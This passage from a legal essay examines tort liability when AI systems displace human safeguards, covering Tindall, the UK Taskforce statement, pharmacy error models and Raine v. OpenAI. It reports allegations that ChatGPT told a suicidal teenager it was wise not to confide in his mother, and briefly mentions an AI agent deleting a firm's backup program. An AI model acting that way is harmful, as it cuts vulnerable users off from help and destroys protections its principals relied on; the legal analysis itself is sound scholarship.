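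Gringras argues that AI companies had no duty to answer health questions, which early chatbots refused to do, but that by choosing to answer them the companies undertook a service that they must recognise as affecting people's safety. If the chatbot had refused, he reasons, the woman would have stayed worried and might have gone to a doctor. He says the partial answer makes her less worried and "crowded out" her motivation to seek care, so she is less likely to go, which increases the risk of harm under section 323. He adds that courts following a 1978 Pennsylvania decision require proof only that the carelessness increased the risk, so she would not have to prove that she would certainly have seen a doctor.

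Reassurance could plausibly lead people to delay seeing a doctor, but Gringras supports this claim with common sense rather than data on what users do next. His study compares the models' answers, so it cannot show how many people put off an appointment after reading them. Some people would never have gone to a doctor, and a mild suggestion to see one if symptoms persist might prompt a few of them to go.

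The O'Malley cases help him because they show that a court can treat a delay caused by false reassurance as the kind of harm this rule covers. But the clerk in those cases told the husband something false about a specific search he had requested, whereas every sentence in the chatbot's reply could be true and the fault would be in what it left out. Murphy weighs against him because the inspector also failed to mention a danger, and the judges held that the employer, a dealership, could not reasonably treat his visit as assurance that there were no dangers. A court would have to decide which case the chatbot's reply resembles, and that depends on what a reasonable user would take the reply to mean. Someone who asks whether her symptoms are worth worrying about, and gets a confident answer addressed to her, has more reason to rely on that answer than the dealership had to rely on the inspector's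 visit.

Gringras argues that a company is responsible only for the service it chose to provide, as in Bell. He is responding to the objection that, if answering a health question creates a duty, search engines, encyclopaedias and library catalogues might be liable for every medical fact they fail to mention. A search engine company undertakes to return links, but a company whose chatbot writes three paragraphs about "your" symptoms undertakes to assess them, so it is fair to ask whether that assessment was careful.

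This deals with the library better than with newer search engines, many of which now place a written answer above the links. It also lets companies reduce their liability by making answers less personal or refusing to answer, and users who cannot easily see a doctor would lose the most if they did. Gringras would prefer companies to give laypeople the full information with suitable context. But the rule cannot force a company that refuses every health question to do this, because that company has undertaken nothing.

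Gringras accepts that courts may not adopt his theory. He also points to *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot to proceed. Those claims concern defects in a product, so they do not depend on what courts decide about undertakings.

### The UK Taskforce's statement

English law similarly recognises that a person can assume responsibility for another by what they say or do. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers supported by the Ministry of Justice, published a legal statement on liability for unintended harm caused by AI. The statement does not bind courts, as Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* notes, but it may influence them. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* reports that courts have widely cited the Taskforce's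 earlier statements, though Whittaker was one of the experts consulted on this one.

According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the Taskforce thinks a developer is more likely to owe a duty if its product has a narrow purpose. For example, the developer of a tool for reading medical scans may owe one if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make errors, that radiologists would find the errors hard to detect, and that the errors would cause harm. The second condition is about whether the human safeguard still works, so the research on automation bias would help a claimant prove it.

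The Taskforce thinks the developer of a foundation model, a general-purpose model on which other companies build products, is unlikely to owe a duty if the harm comes from a use that the developer could not foresee or that nobody had tested enough. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) says that such a developer may owe a duty if both the use and the harm were foreseeable. It mentions *Raine v. OpenAI*, a California case in which the claimants argue that OpenAI had a duty to protect vulnerable users. They allege that ChatGPT contributed to a user's suicide, partly by dissuading him from telling his parents about his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI responds that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than a hundred times.

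Health questions are a foreseeable use of a chatbot, so a company that offers one directly to the public would struggle to argue otherwise. A company that only supplies the underlying model to a hospital's software developer has a better argument.

People who have lost only money face a further obstacle to suing the developer of a model or application. A&O Shearman reports that the Taskforce does not expect courts to treat the developer as the one "making a statement" when a chatbot writes something untrue. The Taskforce thinks courts are more likely to look to the business that uses the chatbot to speak to its customers. If an accountancy firm's chatbot gives a client bad tax advice, the client would therefore do better to sue the firm than the developer.

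The Taskforce suggests that developers may be more likely to have assumed a duty of care if they have previously released updates to address risks of harm. This could give developers a perverse incentive not to release such updates. A&O Shearman thinks other pressures will probably outweigh this incentive, because a developer that leaves a known danger alone makes an injury more likely and may breach a duty that exists for other reasons.

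The authority for the suggestion is modest. The Taskforce cites *Tulip Trading* (2023), in which an owner who said that thieves had taken its cryptocurrency sued the developers of Bitcoin software. The Court of Appeal held only that the developers arguably owed owners a duty, partly because they controlled the software and actively corrected its faults. The arguable duty was also a fiduciary one, which is a duty of loyalty rather than a duty to take care.

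Almost every software company issues updates, so a duty based on updates alone would apply to nearly all of them. A duty makes more sense if it depends, as in Erie, on what people have stopped doing because of the updates. Suppose a hospital tests its scan-reading tool every month against cases with known answers. The developer begins to find and correct errors before the hospital does, and after two years the hospital drops its tests. If the developer then stops looking for errors and tells nobody, the hospital is in much the same position as Stewart at the crossing.

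## The tort rule on displacing other protection

The developer of the scan-reading tool may never have promised the hospital anything, and a patient whose tumour the tool misses will probably not know that the hospital used to test the tool every month. The *interference principle* in English law requires neither a promise nor reliance by the injured person. Under this principle, anyone who foreseeably deters or prevents another person from protecting someone must take reasonable care to provide the help needed. The UK Supreme Court accepted the principle in 2024, in a case about ice on a road.

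### Black ice on the A413

At about half past four on the morning of 4 March 2014, Martin Kendall's car skidded on black ice and rolled into a ditch beside the A413 in Buckinghamshire. Kendall, a former road gritter, realised that the ice was a danger to other drivers. He waved at a passing van and other traffic, then rang the police to report the ice. He was on the phone until they arrived, and he left in an ambulance without trying to stop any more cars.

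The officers put up a "police slow" sign, swept away the debris and asked for a gritter, without saying that it was urgent. After a little over 20 minutes they took down the sign and drove off. About 20 minutes later, Carl Bird lost control on the same ice and hit Malcolm Tindall's car head-on, killing both men.

Tindall's widow, Valerie, sued the chief constable, who asked the courts to end the claim without a trial. The judges therefore assumed her account was true, including that Kendall would have kept warning drivers if the police had not come. She lost, but in *Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (Leggatt and Burrows, 2024) the court accepted most of her legal argument.

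### Why displacing a rescuer makes matters worse

People are generally liable in negligence for making others worse off, but not for failing to protect them. English courts apply this rule to the police as they do to anyone else. To decide whether a defendant made someone worse off, they compare what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had never got involved. In a 1941 case, a public authority took 178 days to mend a sea wall that it could have mended in 14. It was not liable to the flooded landowners, because their land would have stayed under water without its work. By the same logic, police officers who visit an icy road and do nothing useful about the ice have not made the road more dangerous.

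Valerie Tindall's answer was that the police had not left the road as they found it. When they were called, a man was trying to warn drivers, and when they left, nobody was. Leggatt and Burrows agreed that this could count as making matters worse. They adopted a principle from a textbook by Nicholas McBride and Roderick Bagshaw, which has three parts:

1. A knows, or ought to know, that B needs help to avoid some harm.
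2. A knows, or ought to know, that A has done something to put off or prevent someone else from helping B.
3. A must then take reasonable steps to give B the help she needs.

Here A is the police, B is any driver approaching the ice, and the "someone else" is Kendall. Before *Tindall* (2024), no English court had clearly applied the principle, and McBride and Bagshaw had begun to doubt it. The UK Supreme Court's press summary calls the principle's acceptance "an important development". The judges thought the principle followed from the ordinary rule, since a person who takes away someone's protection exposes them to a danger they would not otherwise have faced.

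Leggatt and Burrows drew support from *Capital and Counties* (1997), in which firefighters arrived at a burning building and turned off its sprinklers. The fire destroyed the building. The fire brigade would not have been liable if it had never come, but it was liable for turning off the sprinklers because they would have contained the fire. The judges saw no material distinction between displacing an object and displacing a person. A backup program and a helpful colleague can therefore both count as displaced protection.

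The Court of Appeal had rejected the claim partly because Kendall decided for himself to stop warning drivers and get into the ambulance, without any officer telling him to. The Supreme Court did not think this mattered to causation. It was enough that the arrival of the police led him to stop and leave, because someone in his position would naturally expect them to take charge. It was also no defence that the police had done nothing careless by the time he left. Their activity as a whole could create the danger, and the carelessness could come later, when they drove away from the ice.

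Unlike the moral argument for a duty, the interference principle does not require an invitation or negligent encouragement. A defendant can owe a duty simply by turning up, but only if they could have foreseen that this would displace other protection.

Valerie Tindall's claim failed because it did not meet that requirement. No evidence suggested that Kendall had told the police he was trying to protect other drivers. Even on her account, he had said only that he tried to flag down a van, which is what an injured man looking for help would do. The judges wrote that to the officers he was "a victim, not a rescuer". Even if the officers had ordered him into the ambulance, they would have owed other drivers no duty on this ground, because they had no reason to think he would otherwise have stayed to warn people.

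The police could foresee another crash, because a member of the fire crew told them he was sure another car would crash where Kendall's had. But the rule also required that they be able to foresee that they were displacing someone's protection. Likewise, an AI company may know that its health chatbot sometimes gives bad advice without having any reason to think that people have stopped asking their pharmacists.

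### An ambulance, a waiting room and a helicopter

Two earlier cases fit the principle, although the judges did not use it. In *Kent v Griffiths* (2000), a doctor called an ambulance for a woman having an asthma attack. The ambulance took 40 minutes to arrive, and during that time a call handler twice said it would be there within minutes. The woman stopped breathing and suffered brain damage. Without the false assurances, someone would have driven her to hospital in time. In *Darnley* (2018), a receptionist told a man with a head injury that he would wait four or five hours to be seen, when a nurse would have examined him within half an hour. He went home, collapsed and suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held that the hospital had a duty not to give misleading information that could foreseeably cause physical injury.

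Leggatt and Burrows also disapproved of *OLL* (1997), which had gone the other way. The coastguard had sent a Royal Navy helicopter to the wrong area while canoeists were in trouble at sea, and four children died of hypothermia. The judge dismissed the claim because he thought it would be nonsensical to hold the coastguard liable for misdirecting the Navy's helicopter but not its own. The Supreme Court said this was the right distinction, because the Navy was a separate body that might have saved the children if the coastguard had not interfered.

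So it matters who was providing the help. Suppose an AI company's software wrongly marks a pupil's messages as harmless. If the result goes to the company's own safety team, then on the reasoning in *Tindall* the company has only failed to help. If it goes to a school counsellor who was about to ring the pupil's home, the company has displaced someone else's help.

English law is less generous than American law to people who relied on a service that later lapsed. In *Gorringe* (2004), a highway authority had painted "slow" on a road before a sharp crest, and the word later disappeared. The House of Lords held that the authority did not have to repaint it, because drivers were back where they had been before it was painted. This is hard to reconcile with the American lighthouse case. Under the interference principle, an English claimant needs to show that someone else's protection disappeared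 in the meantime. If residents had put up their own warning sign and taken it down when the authority painted the road, *Gorringe* might have been decided differently, provided that the authority ought to have known about the sign.

### Zelenko and the Restatement

American courts reached a similar idea much earlier. In *Zelenko v. Gimbel Bros.* (1935), a woman fell ill in a New York department store. According to the claim, staff put her in the store's infirmary and left her there for six hours without medical care, and she died. The judge assumed that the store could lawfully have left her where she was. But he refused to dismiss the claim, because a bystander would then have called an ambulance, and the store had put her where no bystander could help.

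He described this as a badly performed undertaking, since the store had begun to look after her. The two ideas overlap in cases like hers, because the store kept everyone else away by taking on the job of helping.

The second Restatement covers intentional and negligent interference with aid in separate sections. Section 326 makes a person liable for intentionally preventing someone from giving another the aid they need to avoid physical harm. Under Section 327, a person who "knows or has reason to know" that a third person is giving such aid, or is ready to give it, is liable for negligently preventing them from doing so.

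Section 327 is narrower than the English principle in two ways that could matter to an AI company. First, its word "prevents" describes persuasion less well than the English "puts off". Second, in the Restatement, people have "reason to know" something only if they already have information from which a reasonable person would infer it. They have no duty to investigate, so a company that never examined how its users behave would have a better defence under section 327 than in England, where the test is what it ought to have known.

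### How this differs from an undertaking

An undertaking always begins with a service, but a person can displace protection without offering one. For example, someone who parks across the entrance to an ambulance station has not undertaken to look after anybody, but may well owe a duty to a patient waiting for an ambulance.

The injured person need not have relied on the defendant either. Malcolm Tindall had no dealings with the police that morning and had probably never heard of Kendall. The argument that the police had assumed responsibility for him failed because they had said and done nothing he could have relied on. The argument based on interference did not require reliance. The American test of increased risk does not require it either, but it does require an undertaking.

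Like the Restatement sections on undertakings, the principle does not obviously help people who have lost only money, because Leggatt and Burrows describe the duty in terms of physical injury.

### Who was displaced, and who knew

Suppose a hospital nurse calls patients every evening for a week after surgery. The hospital then buys an AI app that asks patients about their symptoms and alerts staff if anything looks wrong, and the calls stop. The app misses one patient's infection, which the nurse would have caught.

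The displaced protection is easy to identify here because a particular nurse was making particular calls. It is enough that the hospital ended those calls because it had the app, just as Kendall left because the police had come. The app's provider did not have to tell the hospital to end them. A court would also have to decide how to compare this patient's position with the one he would otherwise have been in, especially if the app catches more infections overall than the nurse did.

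The rule also requires that the provider knew, or ought to have known, about the calls. If its staff helped the hospital plan the change, it clearly knew. Suppose instead that the patient's sister used to visit each evening to take his temperature, and stopped when he told her about the app. The provider has never heard of her, so it can argue, like the police, that the arrangement was private. That argument would be hard to make if the provider had advertised the app to families as a way to stop worrying.

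The case is harder if the provider knows nothing about this sister but knows from its own surveys that relatives tend to visit less once a patient has the app. *Tindall* does not settle whether knowing about a pattern is enough. A provider would stress that the judges looked for evidence about Kendall himself. But they were asking what the police ought to have foreseen, and their answer might have been different if stranded drivers usually stayed to direct traffic. The same reasoning should apply to a company that can see the pattern in its data, and the long record of research on complacency would make it harder for the company to plead ignorance.

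The last step is to ask what care would have been enough. The provider could tell the hospital which infections the app tends to miss, so that the nurse keeps ringing the patients most at risk of them. It would not have to send nurses of its own. The inquest jury thought the police should have put out suitable signs, closed the road and waited for the gritters, but the police did not have to melt the ice themselves. Merely telling Kendall that the police were leaving would have done little good, because a warning to the person displaced helps only if they can still come back, and he was already in an ambulance.

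Proving what would have happened otherwise is often the hardest part for a claimant, and *Capital and Counties* may help. Once the fire brigade had turned off the sprinklers, it had to show that the building would have burned down anyway, and it could not. Valerie Tindall's lawyers wanted the same rule to apply when the displaced protection came from a person, but the Supreme Court did not need to decide the point. If courts accept that argument, the app's provider might have to show that the nurse would have missed the infection too. The patient would still have to prove that the calls stopped because of the app.

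### The allegation in Raine v. OpenAI

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a California case, the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide in 2025 at age 16, allege that ChatGPT displaced human help. They allege that it presented itself as the only confidant who understood him, "actively displacing his real-life relationships" (Duffy, 2025, *Parents of 16-year-old sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT advised on teen's suicide*). Court documents claim that when he wrote of telling his mother about his suicidal thoughts, the chatbot replied that it was "wise" not to open up to her for now (ABC7, *Parents of OC teen sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT helped their son die*).

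OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. It says that ChatGPT advised him to seek help and that he had shown significant risk factors for several years before he used the chatbot, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI adds that the complaint quoted selected parts of his chats that need more context.

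If the allegation about Adam's mother is true, it is in one respect stronger than the claim in *Tindall*, because Adam told the chatbot what he was thinking of doing, whereas Kendall kept his intentions to himself. But possibly no OpenAI employee saw the message, and courts have not yet settled when a company knows, or ought to know, what a user has typed. OpenAI has already contested a similar point. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company argued in a Florida court that it could not have known what the user was planning.

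The allegation is weaker in another respect. Kendall had already tried to warn other drivers, but a mother who does not know her son is in danger is not yet trying to help him. A court might therefore doubt that she was "ready to give" aid under section 327. *Kent* is a closer match, since the false assurances there kept the patient's side from turning to other available help. On the most natural reading, Adam's parents allege that the chatbot put off a request for help.

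OpenAI's figure of more than 100 referrals is relevant because the Supreme Court judged the activity of the police as a whole. Frequent advice to seek help is evidence that the chatbot did not, overall, keep him from getting it. However, a crisis line and a parent are different safeguards, and one reply when he was considering telling his mother could have mattered more than many others. Only the full transcripts could show which account is right. If OpenAI did owe a duty of this kind, it would at least require that the chatbot not advise a child against telling a parent about suicidal thoughts. Whether a company should also alert the parents is much more contentious, because some teenagers might then say nothing.

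Other families allege more broadly, in papers filed in the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026), that the chatbot's persistent memory, human-like manner and round-the-clock availability are "capable of supplanting human relationships". This resembles the point that the police displaced Kendall simply by turning up. It would be difficult to prove that people began using the chatbot before they became lonely.

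On 3 February 2026 the same court grouped *Raine* with 11 other cases, over Adam's father's objection, and paused them all until a judge was appointed to manage them. The group later grew to 19, according to the Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*. In October, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that lawyers had filed four more cases and expected them to join. No ruling had yet been reported on whether OpenAI owed Adam a duty. The court may never need to consider displacement as a separate ground, because the Raines also argue that ChatGPT was a defective product, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains.

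### A user's own precautions

As McBride and Bagshaw formulate it, the principle applies when the defendant puts off "someone else" from helping. Most people who rely on an AI system instead give up a precaution of their own, such as reading the leaflet in the medicine box. Whether the principle extends to them is unsettled.

The best argument for extending the rule is that courts already protect precautions that belong to the claimant. The sprinklers in *Capital and Counties* were in the claimants' own building. The Court of Appeal in that case also imagined a landowner who builds a temporary wall against a flood, which the authority repairing the main sea wall then carelessly destroys. The authority would be liable for the extra flooding unless it could show that this would have happened anyway. It seems arbitrary to hold a defendant liable for destroying a person's wall but not for persuading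 her to destroy it herself. *Darnley* comes close to establishing such liability, because nobody else was about to help the man with the head injury. He was protecting himself by staying in the hospital, and false information led him to leave.

The argument against applying this rule to AI users is that the owners of the sprinklers never chose to turn them off, whereas a user who stops reading leaflets has made a decision. The law usually lets adults bear the consequences of their own decisions. *Darnley* is consistent with this, because the patient relied on false information from the hospital and so did not make a properly informed choice. On that reading, the case does not help a user whom nobody misled.

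The extension is therefore most persuasive when the system removes the precaution, as when the AI agent deleted a firm's backup program, though the firm's loss would have to include property damage or an injury. It is nearly as persuasive when a chatbot falsely tells a patient that her two medicines are safe together and that she does not need to ask a pharmacist. It is weakest when a user gradually stops checking because the answers have always been right. The police in *Tindall* displaced Kendall without a word, so silence alone should not defeat that user's claim. But a court would have a reason to treat the two cases differently, because the user's decision puts only the user at risk, while Kendall's put other people at risk.

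## Whether losing the safeguard leaves the person worse off

Suppose the AI app that replaced the nurse's evening calls misses one patient's infection but catches more infections overall than she did, so patients as a group are safer. A provider could object that when a system is safer than the protection it replaces, nobody is worse off for switching, so the provider has no harm to answer for. It could add that providers should encourage people to switch, and that a law making them pay for doing so would leave people with inferior protection.

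The objection is strong because old safeguards are often poor. The paid testers who let through most of Anthropic's planted dangerous commands provided little protection. Whether the objection succeeds depends on how safe the system is in use and what we compare the system with.

### A pharmacy's error rates

A hypothetical pharmacy fills 10,000 prescriptions a year, and its staff make a mistake in 5 percent of them. A second pharmacist checks every prescription and catches 70 percent of the mistakes, so 150 get through to patients. The pharmacy then buys an AI system to do the staff's part of the work.

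| Arrangement | Mistakes made | Share caught | Mistakes that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, second check | 500 | 70% | 150 |
| AI with 2% errors, attentive check | 200 | 70% | 60 |
| AI with 2% errors, complacent check | 200 | 20% | 160 |
| AI with 2% errors, no check | 200 | 0% | 200 |
| AI with 0.5% errors, no check | 50 | 0% | 50 |

The system makes errors on 2 percent of prescriptions and the staff on 5 percent, but the second pharmacist's check reduced the staff's rate to 1.5 percent. Patients are therefore better off with the system only if the second pharmacist still catches more than a quarter of its errors. Without any check, the system's own error rate would have to be below 1.5 percent. A provider that compares only the 2 percent and 5 percent rates ignores the errors the second pharmacist used to catch.

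At 0.5 percent the objection looks much better, since mistakes fall by two thirds and the pharmacy saves a salary. But suppose the system is down on 1 percent of days. The staff are out of practice by now and make mistakes in 8 percent of prescriptions, and nobody is there to check them. If prescriptions are spread evenly over the year, the number of mistakes that get through is

0.99 × 50 + 0.01 × 800 = 57.5

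This is still far below 150, and the system would have to be down on more than 13 percent of days before the old arrangement produced fewer mistakes. However, a patient who collects her medicine during an outage faces an 8 percent chance of a mistake, compared with 1.5 percent under the old arrangement. Outage days account for 1 percent of prescriptions but 14 percent of mistakes.

The example also treats all mistakes as equally serious. A system that made fewer mistakes could still do more harm if it occasionally got a dose wrong by a factor of ten.

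### Errors that coincide

These figures assume that the errors the AI misses are no harder for the second pharmacist to catch than the ones the staff used to miss, so an attentive check still catches 70 percent of them.

That is often untrue. Suppose half of the AI's 200 mistakes come from patient records that omit an allergy. The pharmacist reads the same records, so she catches only 10 percent of those mistakes. If she catches 70 percent of the rest, 120 mistakes get through instead of 60. The correlation can also be negative. If the AI's typical mistake is an absurd dose that any pharmacist would notice, she might catch nearly all of them, and her check would be worth more than it was before.

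Errors can coincide across patients too. A fault in how the AI handles one drug recurs in every pharmacy that uses the system, whereas a tired pharmacist's mistake affects one patient. Mistakes could therefore come in batches of hundreds even if the yearly average were the same. Such a cluster is easier to spot, provided somebody is still checking. Outages also tend to hit many pharmacies at once, which makes it hard to borrow staff from a nearby one. The 8 percent error rate may therefore be an underestimate.

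### Checks that do damage

So far the second pharmacist can only help. In practice she will sometimes change a correct prescription to a wrong one. Let *p* be the AI's error rate, *d* the share of its errors that she corrects, and *f* the share of its correct prescriptions that she spoils. Her check reduces the number of mistakes only if

*p* × *d* > (1 − *p*) × *f*

Suppose a person checks an AI's work on 10,000 prescriptions, corrects 70 percent of its mistakes, and introduces mistakes into 1 percent of the prescriptions it got right. If the AI errs on 2 percent, she corrects 140 mistakes and adds 98, a modest gain. If it errs on 0.5 percent, she corrects 35 and adds about 100, leaving about 115 mistakes, compared with 50 without her check. At that error rate, her check helps only if she introduces mistakes into fewer than about 0.35 percent of the correct prescriptions.

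*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. This shortfall was small, at 0.23 on a standardised scale (Hedges' g). When the AI was better than the person, the combination scored 0.54 lower than the AI alone, but when the person was better, it outperformed the person alone by 0.46.

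One set of experiments used the same design for several tasks. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 55 percent, and the two together 69 percent. When it was identifying birds, the AI was also right 73 percent of the time, but people were right 81 percent of the time and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. Showing people the AI's explanation or confidence made no significant difference on average.

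In over 95 percent of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much like a pharmacist approving a prescription. But the laboratory tasks may not resemble work in a pharmacy, and the experiments predate current models. As models improve, they will probably outperform people on more tasks.

### Doctors and diagnostic systems

Medicine may be moving in that direction. In a study published in *Science* in April 2026, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center tested an OpenAI reasoning model on diagnosis and care decisions, including in real emergency department cases. The model matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026).

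Microsoft reported a larger gap in the same journal on 22 October. Its system, MAI-DxO, simulates a panel of doctors who decide together what to ask and which tests to order. Nori, Daswani and colleagues explain in *SDBench* that the system starts with a short summary that does not reveal the diagnosis. A second program, the gatekeeper, answers its questions from the full case report and invents a realistic test result where the report has none. A third program scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct.

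Microsoft's AI diagnostic system was right on 83 percent of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36 percent with textbooks and online references and 22 percent without them (EconoTimes, *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, 2026). On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and physicians 47 percent.

These are large differences, but the physicians worked alone. *AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) criticised an earlier version of the study for denying physicians textbooks, imaging resources and colleagues. The published version partly addresses this, and the jump from 22 to 36 percent suggests that the criticism had merit. A hospital would normally refer a baffling case to a specialist or a team, and EconoTimes notes that the study did not include specialist teams. The study therefore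 shows that MAI-DxO beats a lone generalist, which may not be the safeguard a hospital would be giving up.

The study also compared the system with physicians instead of having them check its answers, so it cannot show what such a check would add. Microsoft did not measure patient outcomes either. It plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess in which patients will use the system and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments.

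### Childproof caps

A safety device can pass every test and still make people less safe if it makes them careless. In 1972 the US Food and Drug Administration required protective caps on aspirin and some other drugs. The economist W. Kip Viscusi found that the caps had no significant effect on aspirin poisonings, while the rate at which children swallowed painkillers rose alarmingly. He called this a "lulling effect". Parents may have left stiff caps off the bottles, or stopped putting bottles out of reach because they were supposedly childproof. A parent who has relaxed about medicines in general will also be less careful with bottles that have no special cap.

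Viscusi inferred the parents' behaviour from poisoning rates. Other evidence favours the caps. In *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives*, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) estimates that the packaging prevented about 700 child deaths from aspirin and prescription medicines, after allowing for changes in how much medicine people used and the general fall in accidental child deaths. The two findings are compatible, because Viscusi studied poisonings and CPSC counted deaths. Perhaps children who get past a difficult cap swallow fewer pills, so fewer poisonings are fatal.

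The caps therefore probably did more good than harm, but only a study of families could establish that, because a laboratory test of the cap leaves out what parents do. In the pharmacy example, a count of prescription errors similarly leaves out other problems a second pharmacist may notice, such as a customer who seems confused or is buying something that will react with her prescription.

### Three baselines

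A *baseline* is the situation we compare a person's position with to decide whether she is worse off. Suppose the provider told the pharmacy that its more accurate system would work every day and that the pharmacy could let the second pharmacist go. With outages, 57.5 mistakes get through, and whether this is too many depends on the baseline.

| Baseline | Mistakes per 10,000 | Difference in practice |
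|---|---|---|
| No product at all | 150 | 92.5 fewer |
| Same product without the inducement, attentive check | about 16 | about 41 more |
| Same product without the inducement, complacent check | about 41 | about 16 more |
| The protection the pharmacy was led to expect | 50 | 7.5 more |

The middle rows assume that the second pharmacist introduces no errors into correct prescriptions, and that a pharmacy that kept her could return to its old arrangement during an outage. The gap between these rows matters because people stop checking reliable systems even without encouragement. A provider could fairly argue that, had it not encouraged the pharmacy to give up the check, the pharmacy would have kept a complacent check rather than an attentive one.

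The English interference principle uses the first baseline, since Leggatt and Burrows ask what would have happened if the defendant had never begun the activity. That favours the provider, at least on the yearly totals. But the choice of baseline depends on what counts as the activity. The judges give the example of a driver who forgets the handbrake, so that the car rolls into another vehicle. Forgetting the brake looks like an omission when considered alone, but there would have been no damage without the whole activity of driving. The provider would say that its activity is supplying the system, while a patient would say it is persuading pharmacies to dismiss their second pharmacists, which would lead to the second baseline. *Tindall* does not say how to divide a company's conduct into activities.

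Design-defect law, which makes manufacturers liable for unsafe designs, usually uses the second baseline. In many American states, the injured person has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. A carmaker cannot defend a badly placed fuel tank by proving that its cars are safer than travelling by horse. Similarly, an AI provider that could cheaply have designed its system to keep the pharmacy's staff in practice could not defend itself by showing that the pharmacy does better than it did before. Cost matters because the alternative has to be reasonable. Some courts instead ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, which is closer to the third baseline.

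Under Scanlon's principle of loss prevention, the third baseline applies because the provider created an expectation. The pharmacy expected an error rate of 0.5 percent every day and planned its staffing around that, so it is unprepared during an outage even though results are better on other days. A timely warning that the system will sometimes be down would satisfy the principle if it let the pharmacy arrange cover, because patients would then be about as safe during outages as they used to be.

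So on the same facts, the provider can be at fault under one test but not another. The net-benefit objection depends on the first baseline being the right one. That baseline is reasonable for deciding whether the product should exist, but it cannot show that the provider was entitled to sell it the way it did.

### The average and the patient

Even on the first baseline, some patients can be worse off when the total number of mistakes falls. If the AI's mistakes and the old ones affect unrelated prescriptions, all but about one of the 57 or 58 patients who get the wrong medicine would have got the right one before. Almost 150 others avoid a mistake without ever knowing it. If the same difficult prescriptions cause mistakes under both arrangements, many more of the patients who get the wrong medicine would have got it anyway.

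This does not mean that the provider has wronged the new victims. Nobody could tell before the switch who they would be, and the switch cut each patient's chance of a mistake from 1.5 percent to about 0.6 percent, so every patient had good reason to accept it. Similarly, when a health service adopts a safer vaccine with different side effects, few people would say that it wrongs those who react badly.

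This reply fails once the provider can tell who is at greater risk. When its servers go down, the provider knows that anyone collecting medicine that day faces a risk of 8 percent, and the yearly average doesn't lower that risk. Some groups may be worse off permanently. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 prescriptions are for infants, and the AI gets 4 percent of those wrong. Infants would then receive 20 incorrect prescriptions, compared with 7 or 8 under the old arrangement, even though the AI's overall error rate is still 0.5 percent.

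The objection therefore defeats the duty if the system is safer in actual use, even counting outages, the provider has no reason to think that the switch leaves any group at greater risk, and it has been honest about the protection people would get. The provider must still take ordinary care that its product works, but it has no extra duty when a pharmacist stops checking.

In the pharmacy with outages, the objection only narrows the duty. On a normal day, an attentive check prevents at best one mistake in about 286 prescriptions, and it may cause more mistakes than it prevents. During an outage, returning to the old arrangement would prevent one mistake in about 15 prescriptions. The provider therefore has good reason to help the pharmacy prepare for outages, but little reason to urge it to keep the daily check.

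With the less accurate system, the objection fails outright if the check has become lax or disappeared, because more mistakes get through than before. In many real cases nobody will know which of these situations applies, since few businesses have measured what their safeguards catch. A provider that encouraged a business to drop a safeguard without trying to find out what it caught has little basis for insisting that the safeguard was worthless.

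## The user's own choice, warnings and shared fault

A provider whose system has left a user worse off can still argue that the user chose to give up the safeguard. Nobody forced the pharmacy to dismiss its second pharmacist or the taxpayer to leave her accountant, and adults are normally responsible for their own decisions.

In law, that reply can mean three different things. The user's choice may remove the provider's duty of care, or it may leave the duty in place but break causation, so that the law treats the harm as the user's own doing. In either case, she recovers nothing. Her choice may instead only reduce the damages, so that she still recovers part of her loss.

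Two decisions of the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, show the difference. In *Tomlinson v Congleton* (2003), an 18-year-old ignored signs forbidding swimming, dived into a shallow lake in a public park and broke his neck. The judges held that the council had no duty to protect him from an obvious risk he had freely chosen to take. In *Reeves* (1999), police knew that a prisoner might try to kill himself but left open a hatch in his cell door, which he used to hang himself. The police argued that they had not caused his death because he had killed himself deliberately. The judges disagreed, because the police had a duty to guard against exactly that act. However, they halved the damages because he shared responsibility for his death.

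The reasoning in *Reeves* also applies to induced reliance. If a provider owes a duty because it encouraged users to stop checking, then stopping is the conduct the duty concerns, and the duty would be worthless if that conduct broke the chain of causation. But *Reeves* does little to establish that the duty exists. The police had the man in custody, and the judges regarded duties to protect adults of sound mind from themselves as very rare. *Tomlinson* would help a provider more, though the council there had tried to keep people out of the water, not encouraged them to go in.

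### What a person has to know

A choice can shift responsibility only if the person knew roughly what she was choosing. English judges have long distinguished knowing about a danger from agreeing to bear it. In *Smith v Baker* (1891), a labourer knew that a crane was swinging stones over his head, but the House of Lords held that he had not accepted the risk merely by continuing to work.

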